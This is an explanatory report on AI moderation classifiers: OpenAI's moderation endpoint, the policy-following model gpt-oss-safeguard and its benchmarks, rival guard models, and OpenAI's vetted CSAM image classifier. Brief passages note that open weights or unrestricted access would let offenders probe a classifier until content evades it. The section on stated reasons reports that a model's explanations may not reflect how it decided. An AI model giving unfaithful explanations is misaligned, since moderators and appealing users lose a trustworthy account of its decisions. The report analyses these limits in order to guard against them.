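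Shared training data may be part of the reason. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made models more likely to fail the same people. Their results were mixed for models adapted from the same large general-purpose model, and depended heavily on the method of adaptation. Improvement by one provider also does little for the people whom every service fails. Toups and colleagues found that when one of the commercial services improved, on average only 10% of the gain was on items that both of its rivals had got wrong, although such items made up 27% of the possible gain.

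Some of these errors arise by chance during training. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data and changed only the random seed, a number that determines some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close enough to a published model's. At least one version disagreed with another on 34% of the test texts. For a second classifier, with 16 versions, the figure was 24%. Some disagreements were about statements that human annotators had labeled unanimously.

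Gomez and colleagues overstate the result when they compare it to a judge flipping a coin. Any two of the 35 versions disagreed on only 8.3% of texts, and on a typical disputed text the split was about five versions against thirty, far from even. The researchers also chose datasets designed to be difficult, including one on which the published model was right only 58% of the time, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer conflicts. Still, a person who got an unlucky verdict because of chance in one training run would get the same verdict on every site that shared the model. If sites used different versions, that person would often get a better verdict elsewhere.

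Hedden and Raghavan give the main reply to the critics of monoculture. They argue that a shared hiring algorithm does not leave more people without work, because the number of jobs stays the same. Someone who comes second at one firm can come first at the next, once the first firm's choice has left the pool. But they accept that the argument fails if each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, since more people would then get a job somewhere if the firms used different algorithms. They regard that as unrealistic for hiring, but it describes moderation well, because a forum can publish any number of comments and blocks whatever scores above its threshold.

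A provider could more convincingly reply that variety among classifiers also helps people who post harmful messages. Suppose each classifier catches 90% of scams, and scammers post each scam on three sites. If the sites share a classifier, 10% of scams get through. If they use different classifiers that make independent errors, 27% get through on at least one site, which may be all a scammer needs. A developer who worries more about a persistent harasser than about over-moderation could reasonably prefer the shared classifier.

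Sites that share a classifier can also make different decisions, because the endpoint returns scores and each site can set its own thresholds. This helps people whose messages score near the middle of the range, but a harmless message that scores 0.95 will exceed almost any threshold. A second check does more for people whose harmless messages score that high. ElevenLabs, which makes AI-generated audio, combines OpenAI's endpoint with its own tools. A site can also let users appeal to a human moderator, whose judgement does not depend on the classifier.

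The provider could reduce the element of chance by training several versions and combining their verdicts. Hedden and Raghavan argue that such an ensemble can do at least as well as its component algorithms, though they doubt that it is practical in hiring. A lab could do this more easily because it owns all the versions and does not have to persuade rivals to pool theirs. But it would have to pay to run them all without charging fees for the service.

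The objection is more serious in practice if many of the sites a person uses rely on the same classifier. OpenAI's 2024 announcement names a few customers but gives no total. The arithmetic shows what would happen if one classifier dominated, but there is no public evidence of how close OpenAI's is to that.

### What happens to users' messages

A site that uses the endpoint sends its users' words to another company, and some of those words will be about suicide or sex. How long OpenAI keeps them depends on which kind of moderation the developer uses. OpenAI lists these defaults:

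| | Standalone endpoint | Inline moderation in a text-generation request |
|---|---|---|
| Use for training | No | No, unless the customer opts in |
| Logs for detecting abuse | None | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a risk of harm requires it |
| Other storage | None | At least 30 days in the Responses API; none in Chat Completions, with some exceptions |

Inline moderation has the same retention periods as the generation request it is part of, and that request would leave the same kind of log even without moderation. A developer who only wants to check a forum post can avoid that log by using the standalone endpoint. For generated text, customers can apply for "Zero Data Retention", which keeps their content out of the abuse logs. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw this for particular models and customers, with notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

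European data-protection law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, classes the company as a processor. That leaves most of the duties towards users with the developer, who has to tell them about the transfer and obtain any consent the law requires. If a user asks OpenAI for a copy of their data, the company refers the request to the developer or waits for the developer's permission to answer. Developers with a legal right to audit OpenAI's handling of the data can do so at most once a year and at their own expense.

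OpenAI states in the addendum that no one intends to transfer sensitive data, unless a user "includes it unexpectedly" in free text. This fits moderation badly, because a service with categories for self-harm and sexual content will routinely receive data about health and sex life, which European law specially protects. A developer who runs a mental-health forum can't rely on this statement to describe what the forum will send.

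The contract's "processor" label may not settle the legal question either, because under European law the answer depends on who decides what the data is for. The label fits the standalone endpoint well, since OpenAI returns a score and keeps nothing. It fits the abuse logs less well, because OpenAI keeps those partly to enforce its own policies, and a regulator could treat that as OpenAI's own purpose.

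OpenAI's terms therefore address worries about storage and training well, provided that developers trust the company to follow them. A developer that cannot let messages leave its own systems, such as a hospital with strict confidentiality rules, still needs a model it can run itself.

### From OpenAI's own traffic to everyone's

The privacy question has grown because OpenAI has dropped its 2022 rule limiting the endpoint to content from its own API. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Releases New & Improved GPT-Based Moderation Tools*, written at launch, describes the original limit slightly differently, saying that OpenAI allowed other traffic in a restricted trial.

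The revision that developers compared on OpenAI's forum replaced "We currently disallow other use cases" with a statement that the endpoint was free "for most developers". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, have no rule specific to the moderation endpoint. They require customers to follow the API documentation, and OpenAI's current guide does not limit where the content comes from.

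The same revision changed the definition of a flag from content that broke OpenAI's usage policies to content that is "potentially harmful". This replaced OpenAI's rules for its own customers with a general standard of harm, though nothing in the forum thread indicates that the classifier itself changed at that point. One participant took the new wording to mean that an unflagged result no longer offered any assurance that content complied with OpenAI's rules.

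### Influence over speech and over developers

OpenAI writes the definitions and sets the thresholds behind its flags, so a developer who acts on those flags adopts the company's view of what counts as hate or harassment. This is documented, but any effect on what people can say online has to be inferred. To show an effect, researchers would need to know how many sites use the endpoint, how many keep its defaults, and what those sites would have blocked otherwise. Without it, some would have had a cruder filter, such as a list of banned words, and others would have had no moderation.

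Developers can limit the lab's influence by ignoring a category, setting their own thresholds or moving to another provider, such as Mistral, whose service is also free. But they cannot change the lab's definitions. For example, if a site for older workers wants to block attacks on people for their age but allow ordinary insults, it has to work with a harassment score that covers both.

Inline moderation works only inside requests to OpenAI's own text-generation models, and rate limits depend on a customer's usage tier. A developer who leaves also has to match its rules to another provider's categories and choose new thresholds. These facts suggest that the free endpoint helps OpenAI keep paying customers, but they don't show that the company designed it for that purpose. In 2022 OpenAI had a simpler motive, because the endpoint covered only content from its own models and each harmful answer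 that a developer caught was one fewer for OpenAI to deal with. That motive does not explain why the company now checks other people's content for free. Some forum participants guessed that it was preparing to charge for this. It has not done so, but it could withdraw the free service at any time.

OpenAI's rules on reusing the scores have a clearer effect on competition. Its terms of March 2023 banned customers from using output to develop models that compete with its own, with no exception for classifiers (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), dated August, added an exception that let customers use output to train models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they did not distribute those models or offer them commercially to others. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* kept the exception. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to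 ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, so developers should check the current wording before relying on the exception.

The May 2025 agreement defines output broadly enough to include moderation scores. Under the exception, a forum could run its old posts through the endpoint, train a small classifier on the scores and then stop using OpenAI's service. It would have to be careful not to copy OpenAI's classifier too closely, because the agreement also forbids "model extraction". If the forum published its classifier for other sites, the exception would no longer apply, and a general-purpose harm classifier would probably count as a competitor to OpenAI's. A charity building a free alternative for everyone would therefore need labels from another source.

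## The case for letting developers write the policy

OpenAI's free endpoint does not suit a forum that disagrees with OpenAI's definitions of harm, or a hospital that cannot send messages to an outside company. Both could run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and give it their own written rules. OpenAI released such a model, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025.

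OpenAI worked on the release with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that builds free safety software. ROOST says it launched in February 2025 with $28 million. Its *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* argues that platforms should set their own content policies instead of adopting OpenAI's, and be able to change them quickly as new harms appear. It also argues that closed systems concentrate risk, while researchers and developers can study and improve open ones. Developers can keep using a model they have downloaded, whereas OpenAI could withdraw its free endpoint.

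OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) makes a narrower case, recommending the model for harms that are new or hard to define, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for uses where a well-explained label matters more than a fast one. OpenAI still offers the endpoint for everything else.

ROOST was not independent when it praised the model. OpenAI helped found ROOST, along with Google, Roblox and Discord, and ROOST helped test the model before its release.

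### From a written policy to a verdict

gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a piece of text. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict in the format that the policy asks for, such as a 0 or 1, or the number of the broken rule. The developer can set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high.

The classifiers behind the moderation endpoint learn a rule from what the examples labelled as harmful have in common, without being given a policy. They can learn the wrong rule, as OpenAI's early classifiers did when they associated "#" signs with hate. Changing the rule requires relabelling examples and retraining the classifiers.

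OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which the company wrote with ROOST, recommends a policy in four parts. One use OpenAI suggests is a gaming forum that wants to classify posts about cheating. Its policy might look like this (the wording is invented, and an aimbot is software that aims for the player):

- **Instructions:** Return 1 if the post breaks the policy and 0 if it does not.
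- **Definitions:** "Cheating" means using software or codes to gain an advantage that the normal game does not give.
- **Criteria:** A post breaks the policy if it helps readers to cheat in online matches. Complaining about cheaters is allowed.
- **Examples:** "Free aimbot, message me" is 1. "How do I report an aimbot?" is 0.

Suppose the moderators replace "in online matches" with "in any part of the game". The correct verdicts are then:

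| Post | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| "This aimbot still works in ranked matches. Link in my profile." | 1 | 1 |
| "I'm sure the player who beat me had an aimbot." | 0 | 0 |
| "Type this code in story mode for unlimited ammo." | 0 | 1 |

The new rule applies from the next request. With a trained classifier, the forum would first have to find and relabel enough posts about story mode to retrain it.

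However, a model may not give the verdicts that the policy calls for. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), four general-purpose models judged records of AI agents' behaviour against a written safety policy. The models clearly took the policy into account. Replacing a strict version with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, depending on the model, almost always in the expected direction.

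*LPG* (2026) reports a harder experiment, in which researchers took texts that violated a policy and deleted only the violated rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which its makers trained to apply custom policies, switched in only 36%. It may have learned a general idea of what is unsafe and relied on that when the policy had no matching rule. Neither experiment included gpt-oss-safeguard.

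### What OpenAI released and what it kept

gpt-oss-safeguard is based on Safety Reasoner, a model that OpenAI uses internally. To train Safety Reasoner, the company gave a reasoning model policies and content to label, and rewarded it when its judgements matched those of human experts.

Safety Reasoner is too slow and expensive to check everything. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers, similar to those behind the moderation endpoint, to flag content on either subject. Safety Reasoner then checks the flagged content against a detailed taxonomy. The fast classifiers need high recall because Safety Reasoner never receives what they miss. If they flagged 95% of harmful content and Safety Reasoner caught 90% of that (both rates are invented), the two together would catch 85.5%.

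For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks the output in stages and can block it before generation finishes. In some other cases it runs in the background so that users don't have to wait, and OpenAI steps in later if necessary. OpenAI often launches a product with strict policies and a lot of computing power for Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the real risks. In some launches before October 2025, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute.

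OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, with 21 billion and 117 billion parameters. Even the larger one fits on a single high-end graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification, subject to a short usage policy. According to OpenAI, neither model is available through its API, so developers pay for their own hardware or hosting and get no technical support from the company. OpenAI receives none of the data, which solves the hospital's problem. Both models handle only text.

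OpenAI did not release Safety Reasoner itself, or the policies and labelled examples behind it. Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* welcomes the release but points out that OpenAI has been open about the technology but not the norms. ROOST overstated the release by describing it as access to a moderation model "currently used" in major products. OpenAI tested Safety Reasoner as a separate model, and it beat the released ones on two of three tests.

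Even so, developers can inspect gpt-oss-safeguard in ways that a hosted service does not allow. They can test it privately as often as they like, retrain it on their own examples and keep the same version indefinitely, so an upgrade never changes their results without warning. But OpenAI cannot fix faults in copies that people have already downloaded, and open weights also help people who want to avoid detection.

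### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three classification tests. In the first, an internal test, each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it classified the text correctly under all of them. The second test used OpenAI's public 2022 collection, and the third used ToxicChat, a public set of questions that people had put to an open-source chatbot. The paper reports F1 for both public tests.

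| Model | Several policies at once, accuracy | 2022 collection, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The last two rows are the general-purpose models that OpenAI adapted to make gpt-oss-safeguard. The extra training added 12 to 14 points when there were several policies, but only about 3 to 4 on the public tests. A model with 46.3% accuracy across several policies could be much more accurate on each one. For example, if there were five policies and mistakes on each were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right 47% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies,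 so readers can't calculate the error rate for a single one.

For the public tests, OpenAI used its own safety policies or a short prompt adapted from them. The results therefore give little evidence of how well the classifier would apply a policy that a developer invents, such as one on cheating in games. OpenAI also left its moderation endpoint out of the comparison, although many developers will be choosing between the two.

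### Tests by others

*BELLS-O* (2026) compares gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with OpenAI's endpoint, using about 100 harmful items in each category. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 94.2% of the privacy violations, while the endpoint, which has no category for privacy, caught 46.2%. On hate speech, the endpoint did slightly better, catching 76.0% against 71.2%. These are detection rates only, so they don't show which system flags more harmless content.

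The size and structure of the policy make a great difference. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could list exactly the rules that a conversation broke, using 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, with three policies written for each. The easiest policies had about 16 separate rules. The next level added exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can create one. In the gaming example, an exception might allow codes for story mode, and a condition might ban even those if the post links to a download. The hardest policies had a similar structure but used invented concepts that could not have appeared in any model's training data.

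| | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

Exact agreement is a strict standard when a conversation breaks about six rules on average. Language models also wrote the conversations and policies and supplied the labels, although human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they checked. The fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is still too large for strict scoring or a few wrong labels to explain.

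Much of it disappears when the model checks a conversation against one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions and conditions attached. gpt-oss-safeguard can evidently apply a complicated rule but does worse with a long policy. In its guide, OpenAI recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, though it says the model can handle about 10,000. Just the exceptions and conditions that Zhang and colleagues added come to about 1,200 tokens. Splitting a policy into single rules is a practical remedy, but a policy with 29 rules then needs 29 calls for each conversation.

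The results were much better in a test by Mistral AI, which makes a rival model and so had no reason to favour gpt-oss-safeguard. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) asked models one short question at a time, such as whether a text describes deliberate physical harm. Some of the texts described a closely related harm, such as kidnapping, so a model could not succeed just by recognising harm in general. The highest F1 score was 94.1%, for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, compared with 91.3% for Mistral's own Shieldstral. Together, the two sets of results suggest that gpt-oss-safeguard is reliable with short, separate rules but unreliable with a rulebook.

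Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, put Meta's content policy at about 26,000 words and that of the social network Bluesky at about 3,000. They tested general-purpose models on 4,000 Bluesky posts they had labelled themselves. When given only the names and short definitions of the categories, the models flagged far more posts than the human labellers did. Adding the detailed rules cut flags roughly in half and raised F1 by up to 25%.

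On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy, while Bluesky's own moderation system reached 0.22. Only 27 of the posts were harmful. Gemini caught about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 other posts, while Bluesky's system caught about 3 and wrongly flagged none. This supports the idea that a capable model can apply a written policy of moderate length, but the sample is too small to show how well.

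Majumdar and colleagues also tried giving the models examples of past decisions instead of the rules. Gemini did about as well, at 0.59, but each decision took about three times as long and cost three times as much.

### Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and newer models

Developers can choose from several other open-weight safety classifiers:

| Model | Maker | Parameters | Input | Result | Accepts a new policy |
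|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 21 or 117 billion | Text | Reasoning and verdict | Yes |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | Text and images | Verdict | No |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 9 billion | Text | Score | Disputed |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Google | 4 billion | Images | Score | Disputed |
| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | 3 billion | Text and images | Score | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | 4 billion | Text and images | Verdict, with optional reasoning | Yes |

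Mistral classes both versions of ShieldGemma as adaptable, but Zhang and colleagues count them among models with a fixed taxonomy. OpenAI's guide also puts ShieldGemma in the fixed group.

Llama Guard does badly outside its own taxonomy. On the random Bluesky posts, it had an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model Meta built it from. Giving it Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. Its specialised training apparently made it worse at applying rules other than Meta's.

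Classifiers have even more trouble following a developer's policy on images than on text, so for now the case for developer-written policies is much weaker for images. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) scores models on five levels of policy. Llama Guard scored 100 on one level and 0 on three others. ShieldGemma 2 averaged 27.5, while the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 48.7. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar weakness in several models, which often recognise a risky picture but don't change their verdict when the policy changes.

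### Accuracy, speed and cost

OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared gpt-oss-safeguard's accuracy with that of a classifier their company, Reflection, trained on a fixed policy with 14 categories. They gave gpt-oss-safeguard the same policy as a prompt.

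| | Iris Content Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on users' requests | 88.8% | 76.5% |
| F1 on chatbots' answers | 89.0% | 67.9% |
| Harmful requests caught, with at most 5% of safe ones flagged | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Harmful answers caught, with at most 5% of safe ones flagged | 93.2% | 35.4% |
| Computing power per item | 1 | 3 |

Reflection wrote the policy, trained its model on it and built the test, so its model had a large advantage. The gap was smaller on public tests, where Reflection's model averaged an F1 of 94.1% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b averaged 88.6%. Reflection had removed requests from these tests if their labels conflicted with its policy. OpenAI's model caught more of the harmful requests about hacking than Reflection's did.

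The 35.4% figure comes from a problem with thresholds. gpt-oss-safeguard gives a verdict, not a score. A developer can construct a score from the probability the model assigns to each possible verdict, but once the model has reasoned to a conclusion, that probability is usually close to 0 or 1. By default, the model flagged 10.1% of the safe answers. To get that below 5%, Ovalle and colleagues had to set the threshold so high that most of the harmful answers fell below it too. With a limit of 10%, the model would have caught 67.4% of the harmful answers. This is awkward for developers who need to match the number of flags to the hours their moderators have.

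Reasoning also takes time. At the high setting, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b generated an average of 1,758 tokens, or about 7,000 characters, to reach one verdict. At the low setting it generated 146 tokens and caught 40.6% of harmful requests under the 5% limit, compared with 66.1% at the high setting. The two runs used different software, so these results are not strictly comparable. A forum with a few hundred posts a day can use the high setting, but it is probably too slow for a live chat service. OpenAI advises running a faster classifier first.

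Newer models avoid some of these drawbacks. Shieldstral answers a question about the content with a single token, "yes" or "no", and its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of both. Mistral trained it on about 54 million samples, many of which paired the same text with one question that fitted it and another that did not. On Reflection's test, under the 5% limit, it caught 65.7% of harmful answers, more than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, but only 40.4% of harmful requests, which was fewer. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a small model that can apply a custom policy with or without reasoning. ROOST has also welcomed Zentropi's CoPE-B-A4B as a fast, cheap model that accepts long policies.

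Developers can also use a written policy to label training data for a classifier. Reflection's training data included about 60,000 records that a panel of language models had labelled according to its policy. Where human annotators checked the labels, they agreed with the panel on 88% of requests and 83% of answers. A forum could start with gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI recommends for labelling in bulk, and train a small classifier on its labels once the policy stops changing. The charity that could not build a free classifier from the endpoint's scores could get its labels this way, because the model's licence lacks the restriction in OpenAI's service terms. The charity would still need realistic content to label, and its classifier would inherit gpt-oss-safeguard's mistakes.

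### Writing a policy and keeping track of it

A policy that anyone can change in a minute is also easy to change carelessly. Retraining a classifier at least produces a new file, but an employee can edit a prompt and leave no record of the old wording. The forum may then be unable to explain why it removed a post in March and allowed the same post in April. OpenAI's guide encourages teams to try alternative definitions on live traffic, which makes keeping records more important.

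Rewriting a policy can change a model's verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. Weng and colleagues rewrote policies and had three annotators confirm that the meaning was unchanged. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that changed when the same prompt was rerun. Moving the exceptions to the front had the largest effect in three of the four models. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no changes beyond those from rerunning the prompt, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

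Developers can protect themselves by treating each wording of the policy as a new version of the classifier. They can number it, test it on a fixed set of labelled posts before using it, and store the number with every verdict. Osprey, ROOST's free software for applying rules to activity on a platform, can log the model's rationale and the policy category it returned, but the developer still has to keep the text of the policy.

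Small teams may also write bad policies. OpenAI's guide warns against words such as "generally" and "usually". It advises developers to state which rule takes priority when two conflict and to send ambiguous cases to a person. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which can leave gaps in protection or make filters too broad.

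The company's answer was to publish ready-made policies for products that teenagers use. They cover six areas:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on media, and the organisation everyone.ai helped OpenAI decide what its teen safety policies for developers should cover and how to handle difficult cases. OpenAI released the policies after a year of lawsuits from families of young people who had died after long interactions with ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers*. The policies also work with other companies' models.

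OpenAI calls them a starting point and says they do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies. Its announcement gives no error rates for them. A developer who copies them unchanged into a homework helper again relies on OpenAI's definitions of harm. But unlike developers who use the moderation endpoint, this developer can read the definitions in full and rewrite any sentence they disagree with.

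### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

ROOST values gpt-oss-safeguard partly because it can explain its decisions. If an explanation shows that the model misread a rule, a moderator can correct the rule's wording. A score of 0.7 alone wouldn't reveal the misreading. But a model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision. OpenAI warns in its technical report that the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't match the developer's policy.

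Zhang and colleagues found that the models they tested often made errors because they matched keywords without checking how the text used them. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes judged that the chatbot endorsed a claim it had quoted or denied. On a gaming forum, a model could make the same mistake with a post that quotes an aimbot advertisement to warn people about it. The model could cite the correct rule and give a fluent reason for removing the post, and a hurried moderator might accept it.

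A better check is to change the policy and see whether the verdict changes. If the forum deletes its rule on cheating and the model still flags posts about aimbots, the rule was not the reason for the flag, even if it appeared in the model's explanation. Developers can run this test on a few dozen posts before relying on the model's explanations in appeals. OpenAI advises against showing the raw reasoning to general users, so a forum that wants to explain removals to its users should ask the model for a short, separate rationale and have a moderator check it.

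## The case for restricted access: OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard and give it any policy, but OpenAI offers its classifier for images of child sexual abuse only to organisations it has vetted. It released the classifier on 16 November 2026. Vetted organisations use it free through OpenAI's API, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US non-profit that receives companies' reports of such material, helped OpenAI design, train and evaluate the classifier.

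The case for vetting is that child sexual abuse material (CSAM) differs from the content that other safety classifiers handle. It is illegal to possess, companies have legal duties when they find it, and an offender with unrestricted access to a classifier could keep altering an image until the classifier no longer flagged it.

### Possession, testing and the duty to report

*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that possessing these images is a crime in most of the world. NCMEC's *Child Sexual Abuse Material* adds that each time someone shares an image, it traumatises the victim again. Developers therefore can't test this classifier as they would others, by collecting examples, labelling them and counting the mistakes. OpenAI also couldn't publish a collection of these images, as it could with the text it used to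 test its moderation endpoint.

Developers can still learn from their own reviewers what share of the flags were right. Counting the abuse images that the classifier missed is much harder. If one upload in 100,000 showed abuse (an invented rate), reviewers would need to view about ten million uploads to find 100 such images. In practice, developers depend on the provider for an estimate of the classifier's recall, the share of abuse images it flags.

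US federal law (section 2258A of title 18) requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they have actual knowledge of it, and to preserve what they reported for a year. It does not require them to search for such material. A company that installs a classifier therefore takes on the work of reviewing, reporting and storing material it might otherwise not have found.

ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) states that child safety hotlines get most of their reports from a few companies, and that thousands of other registered providers send too few or none. ROOST, the non-profit that also worked with OpenAI on this release, blames a lack of tools and believes that many more organisations want to help. Given the law, however, some providers may prefer not to know about abuse images on their services. A free classifier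 removes the lack of tools but not this reluctance.

### Known images and new ones

Companies have two main ways to detect CSAM, and they need both. The older one, hash matching, finds copies of images already verified as abuse. Software turns each upload into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of known abuse images. The hashes are "perceptual", so a resized or compressed copy usually still matches. The dominant hash-matching tool is Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers notes that a company needs the matching technology and a hash list, and that not every service supplies both.

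Hash matching can't find an image that nobody has reported yet, and such images are increasingly common. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) reports that NCMEC received nearly 100 reports a day in 2024 of financial sextortion, in which someone threatens to share sexual images of a victim unless the victim pays. These images are often new, as are those made with generative AI. New images also matter most for rescuing children, because they are the most likely to show ongoing abuse.

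A classifier estimates from an image's visual features whether it shows abuse, even if the image is not on any list. François and colleagues describe two ways to build one. One is to train it on confirmed abuse images. The other avoids illegal material by combining a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. This proxy method can miss an image if the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. A model trained on confirmed abuse images can pick up other signs.

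OpenAI used the first method. Its moderation endpoint does neither job, because the "sexual/minors" category covers only text.

### Training, definitions and the two signals

The model card OpenAI (2026) published with the classifier covers its architecture, definitions, data handling, training and known limitations. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the partnership with NCMEC let OpenAI train and evaluate the model on access-controlled data from past cases. This gave OpenAI access to confirmed examples that almost no other AI developer could lawfully assemble.

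The card has a section on deduplication, the removal of repeated images from a dataset. This step is especially important here because abuse images circulate for years in many slightly different copies. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the test, the classifier may recognise the image from training. The classifier is meant to handle new images, and the test would then overstate how well it does so.

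The classifier's main signal is a score for how likely an image is to be CSAM. A second signal indicates whether suspected CSAM may be AI-generated. OpenAI describes the classifier as the first broadly available one with a specific signal for this. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) explains that the second signal can help staff decide which images to review first. OpenAI also has internal signals for severe subcategories, which the card describes separately.

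A reviewer with a long queue has good reason to start with photographs, since a photograph may show a child who needs rescuing now. But a real photograph wrongly marked as AI-generated could wait at the bottom of the queue. An AI-generated image can also have a real victim, for example when someone alters an ordinary photo of a classmate. The signal is therefore safer for setting the order of review than for deciding which images to skip.

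It may matter to prosecutors too. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* notes that many CSAM laws predate synthetic media, and asks US states to make clear that they cover AI-generated and digitally altered material. Until states do, a company may have to determine whether an image is real, altered or AI-generated to know which law applies.

According to ROOST, OpenAI admits in the card that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and on some demographic groups, and that it has not been tested on video. Sites that host video clips therefore can't assume that the published results apply to those clips.

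### Four tests that measure four things

OpenAI estimated the classifier's performance on images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT, and three companies tried it before the release. fal hosts image and video generators for developers, invideo AI makes a video generator, and SafetyKit sells software for reviewing content. Newsroom America gives their results:

| Tester | Result | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
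| OpenAI | An estimated 48% fewer flags, with about the same number of abuse images found | Images flagged by its existing tool |
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% as new CSAM | High-confidence flags |
| invideo AI | One in four led to a ban | Flagged cases |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% | Cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children |

OpenAI's result is a reduction in reviewers' workload. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 showed abuse (both numbers are invented), the new classifier would flag 520 and still find about 100 that did. The share of flags that were correct would rise from 10% to about 19%. OpenAI also reports that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, but this follows from the 48% drop in flags and is not a second improvement.

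The comparison also doesn't show how many abuse images both tools missed. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* states that OpenAI runs a classifier from Thorn, a child safety non-profit, on content uploaded to its products. If that was the existing tool, the result is a rare direct comparison of two of the few classifiers on the market.

An organization can use a more accurate classifier to find more abuse with the same amount of human review, or to find the same amount with less review. The ChatGPT comparison shows the second choice. Less review saves money and protects staff, since looking at this material all day can harm their mental health. A hotline looking for children in danger might prefer to keep its workload the same and find more of them. OpenAI explains in the card how it selected the version it launched, but each customer still has to choose a threshold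 for its own service.

fal's 72% is precision, but only for the classifier's most confident flags. It gives no information about lower scores or about images that got no flag. The remaining 28% were not necessarily harmless either, because reviewers may have found known abuse images or other illegal content among them.

The figure from invideo AI depends on the company's rules as much as on the classifier. A person who tries to find abuse material in ChatGPT gets a warning and loses access for 24 hours, and risks account closure only after repeated violations. A company with a similar rule would ban few people even if every flag were correct. Another company might ban someone for an image that was not CSAM but broke a different rule.

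SafetyKit's 90% figure measures recall on drawings and animations only. It does not account for false positives, so the classifier could have reached 90% while also flagging many harmless cartoons.

One classifier could produce three very different percentages on the same day. In an invented example, a site receives 100 abuse images among a large number of harmless ones. The classifier flags 360 images, 100 of them with high confidence:

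| | Flags | Abuse images among them |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 100 | 72 |
| Lower confidence | 260 | 18 |
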